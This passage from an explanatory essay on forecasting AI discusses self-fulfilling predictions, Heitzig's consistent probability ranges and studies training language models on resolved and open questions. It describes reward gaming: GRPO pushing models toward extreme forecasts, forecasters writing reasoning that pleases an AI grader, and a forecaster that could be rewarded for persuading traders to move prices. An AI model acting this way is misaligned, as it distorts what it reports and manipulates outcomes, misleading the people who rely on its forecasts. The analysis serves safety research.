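Heitzig offers another version that includes every self-fulfilling number. For the founder, the range is 10% to 90%. This treats the optimistic and pessimistic forecasts equally, but it gives her little to act on. It also affects her prospects. In his example, a founder who hears this range has about a 41% chance of success. Heitzig accepts this influence because he only wants to remove the AI's choice. People still have to decide which version to use. The least fixed point covers everything from 0% to 100% only if no narrower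 set is consistent, while the version with every self-fulfilling number can be that wide even when one is, for example if 0% and 100% are both self-fulfilling.

The method could fit into the Scientist AI. The predictor would estimate the result of each possible report, and the outer program would search for the smallest consistent set. Developers could still score the predictor's individual probabilities with an ordinary scoring rule, as long as the choice of report never affected its training. A guardrail could also use a range for the probability of harm to determine whether to release an answer, withhold it or refer the decision elsewhere.

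### Language models trained as forecasters

Developers who train language models to forecast usually remove the models' influence more simply, by asking about events that are already over. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) used 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket and later added 100,000 automatically generated ones. Their 14-billion-parameter model read news headlines from before a chosen date, gave a probability and received the negative squared error as its reward.

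On 1,265 later questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.190 when the researchers combined seven forecasts for each question. Lower scores are better. The model scored 0.215 before training, OpenAI's o1 scored 0.202 and Polymarket's prices scored 0.151.

The same experiments show that a proper scoring rule doesn't guarantee honest forecasts even when the forecaster can't affect the outcome. A common training method, GRPO, compares several answers to the same question and divides the differences in their rewards by the typical size of those differences. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and the model forecasts 70% in one answer and 100% in another. The expected squared errors are 0.21 and 0.30, so 70% is the better forecast. But with only two answers, dividing by the spread makes every win or loss the same size. The 100% forecast wins whenever the event happens, which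 is 70% of the time, so training favors it.

In a model trained with ordinary GRPO, 39% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0% or 100%. That share fell to 8% when the researchers stopped dividing by the spread of the rewards.

In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 2,113 resolved Polymarket questions to search for its own evidence. Because the model searched the live web, they used three filters to try to remove anything published after the forecast date. On 265 new questions, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5.

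Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model. The models weren't given market prices, and the test left out questions whose prices were already near 0% or 100%. Training had a clearer effect on calibration, reducing the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies from 0.185 to 0.128.

Other projects rely on settled events. *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025) used 9,800 training questions that had all resolved by mid-December 2024. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) generated questions from news articles, with an instruction that the answer must have already happened or be happening now.

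Training on settled events is much like training the Scientist AI on its fixed dataset. But these forecasters begin as language models trained on ordinary text. Bengio and colleagues want to train their predictor from scratch on specially prepared data, so that it doesn't acquire human goals by imitation.

*FutureWorld* is an exception because its questions are still open when the model answers them. Each evening, the model receives about 500 questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall within a certain range. The system stores the forecasts and calculates the rewards about 24 hours later. Three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training. The system discarded about 36% of questions on average because no answer was available at the scheduled time.

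One day is little time for a stored forecast to affect anything, and no forecaster can change the weather in Dallas. Some other outcomes would be easier to influence. The project's separate test benchmark includes a question about which words Google will say on its next earnings call, and the chief executive of Coinbase settled bets of that kind in a few seconds by saying the words.

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) also trained a forecaster on questions that had not yet resolved, but left the outcomes out of the reward. Another AI model graded the forecaster's work against a set of criteria while the 680 questions were still open. The forecaster therefore had nothing to gain from changing an event, though it could gain from writing reasoning that looked good to the grader.

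Developers can also reward a model for matching market prices, which are available long before the event. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that these prices can reflect herding, thin trading and traders' mistakes. A widely read forecaster trained this way could also earn a reward by persuading traders to move the price towards its forecast, however the event turned out.
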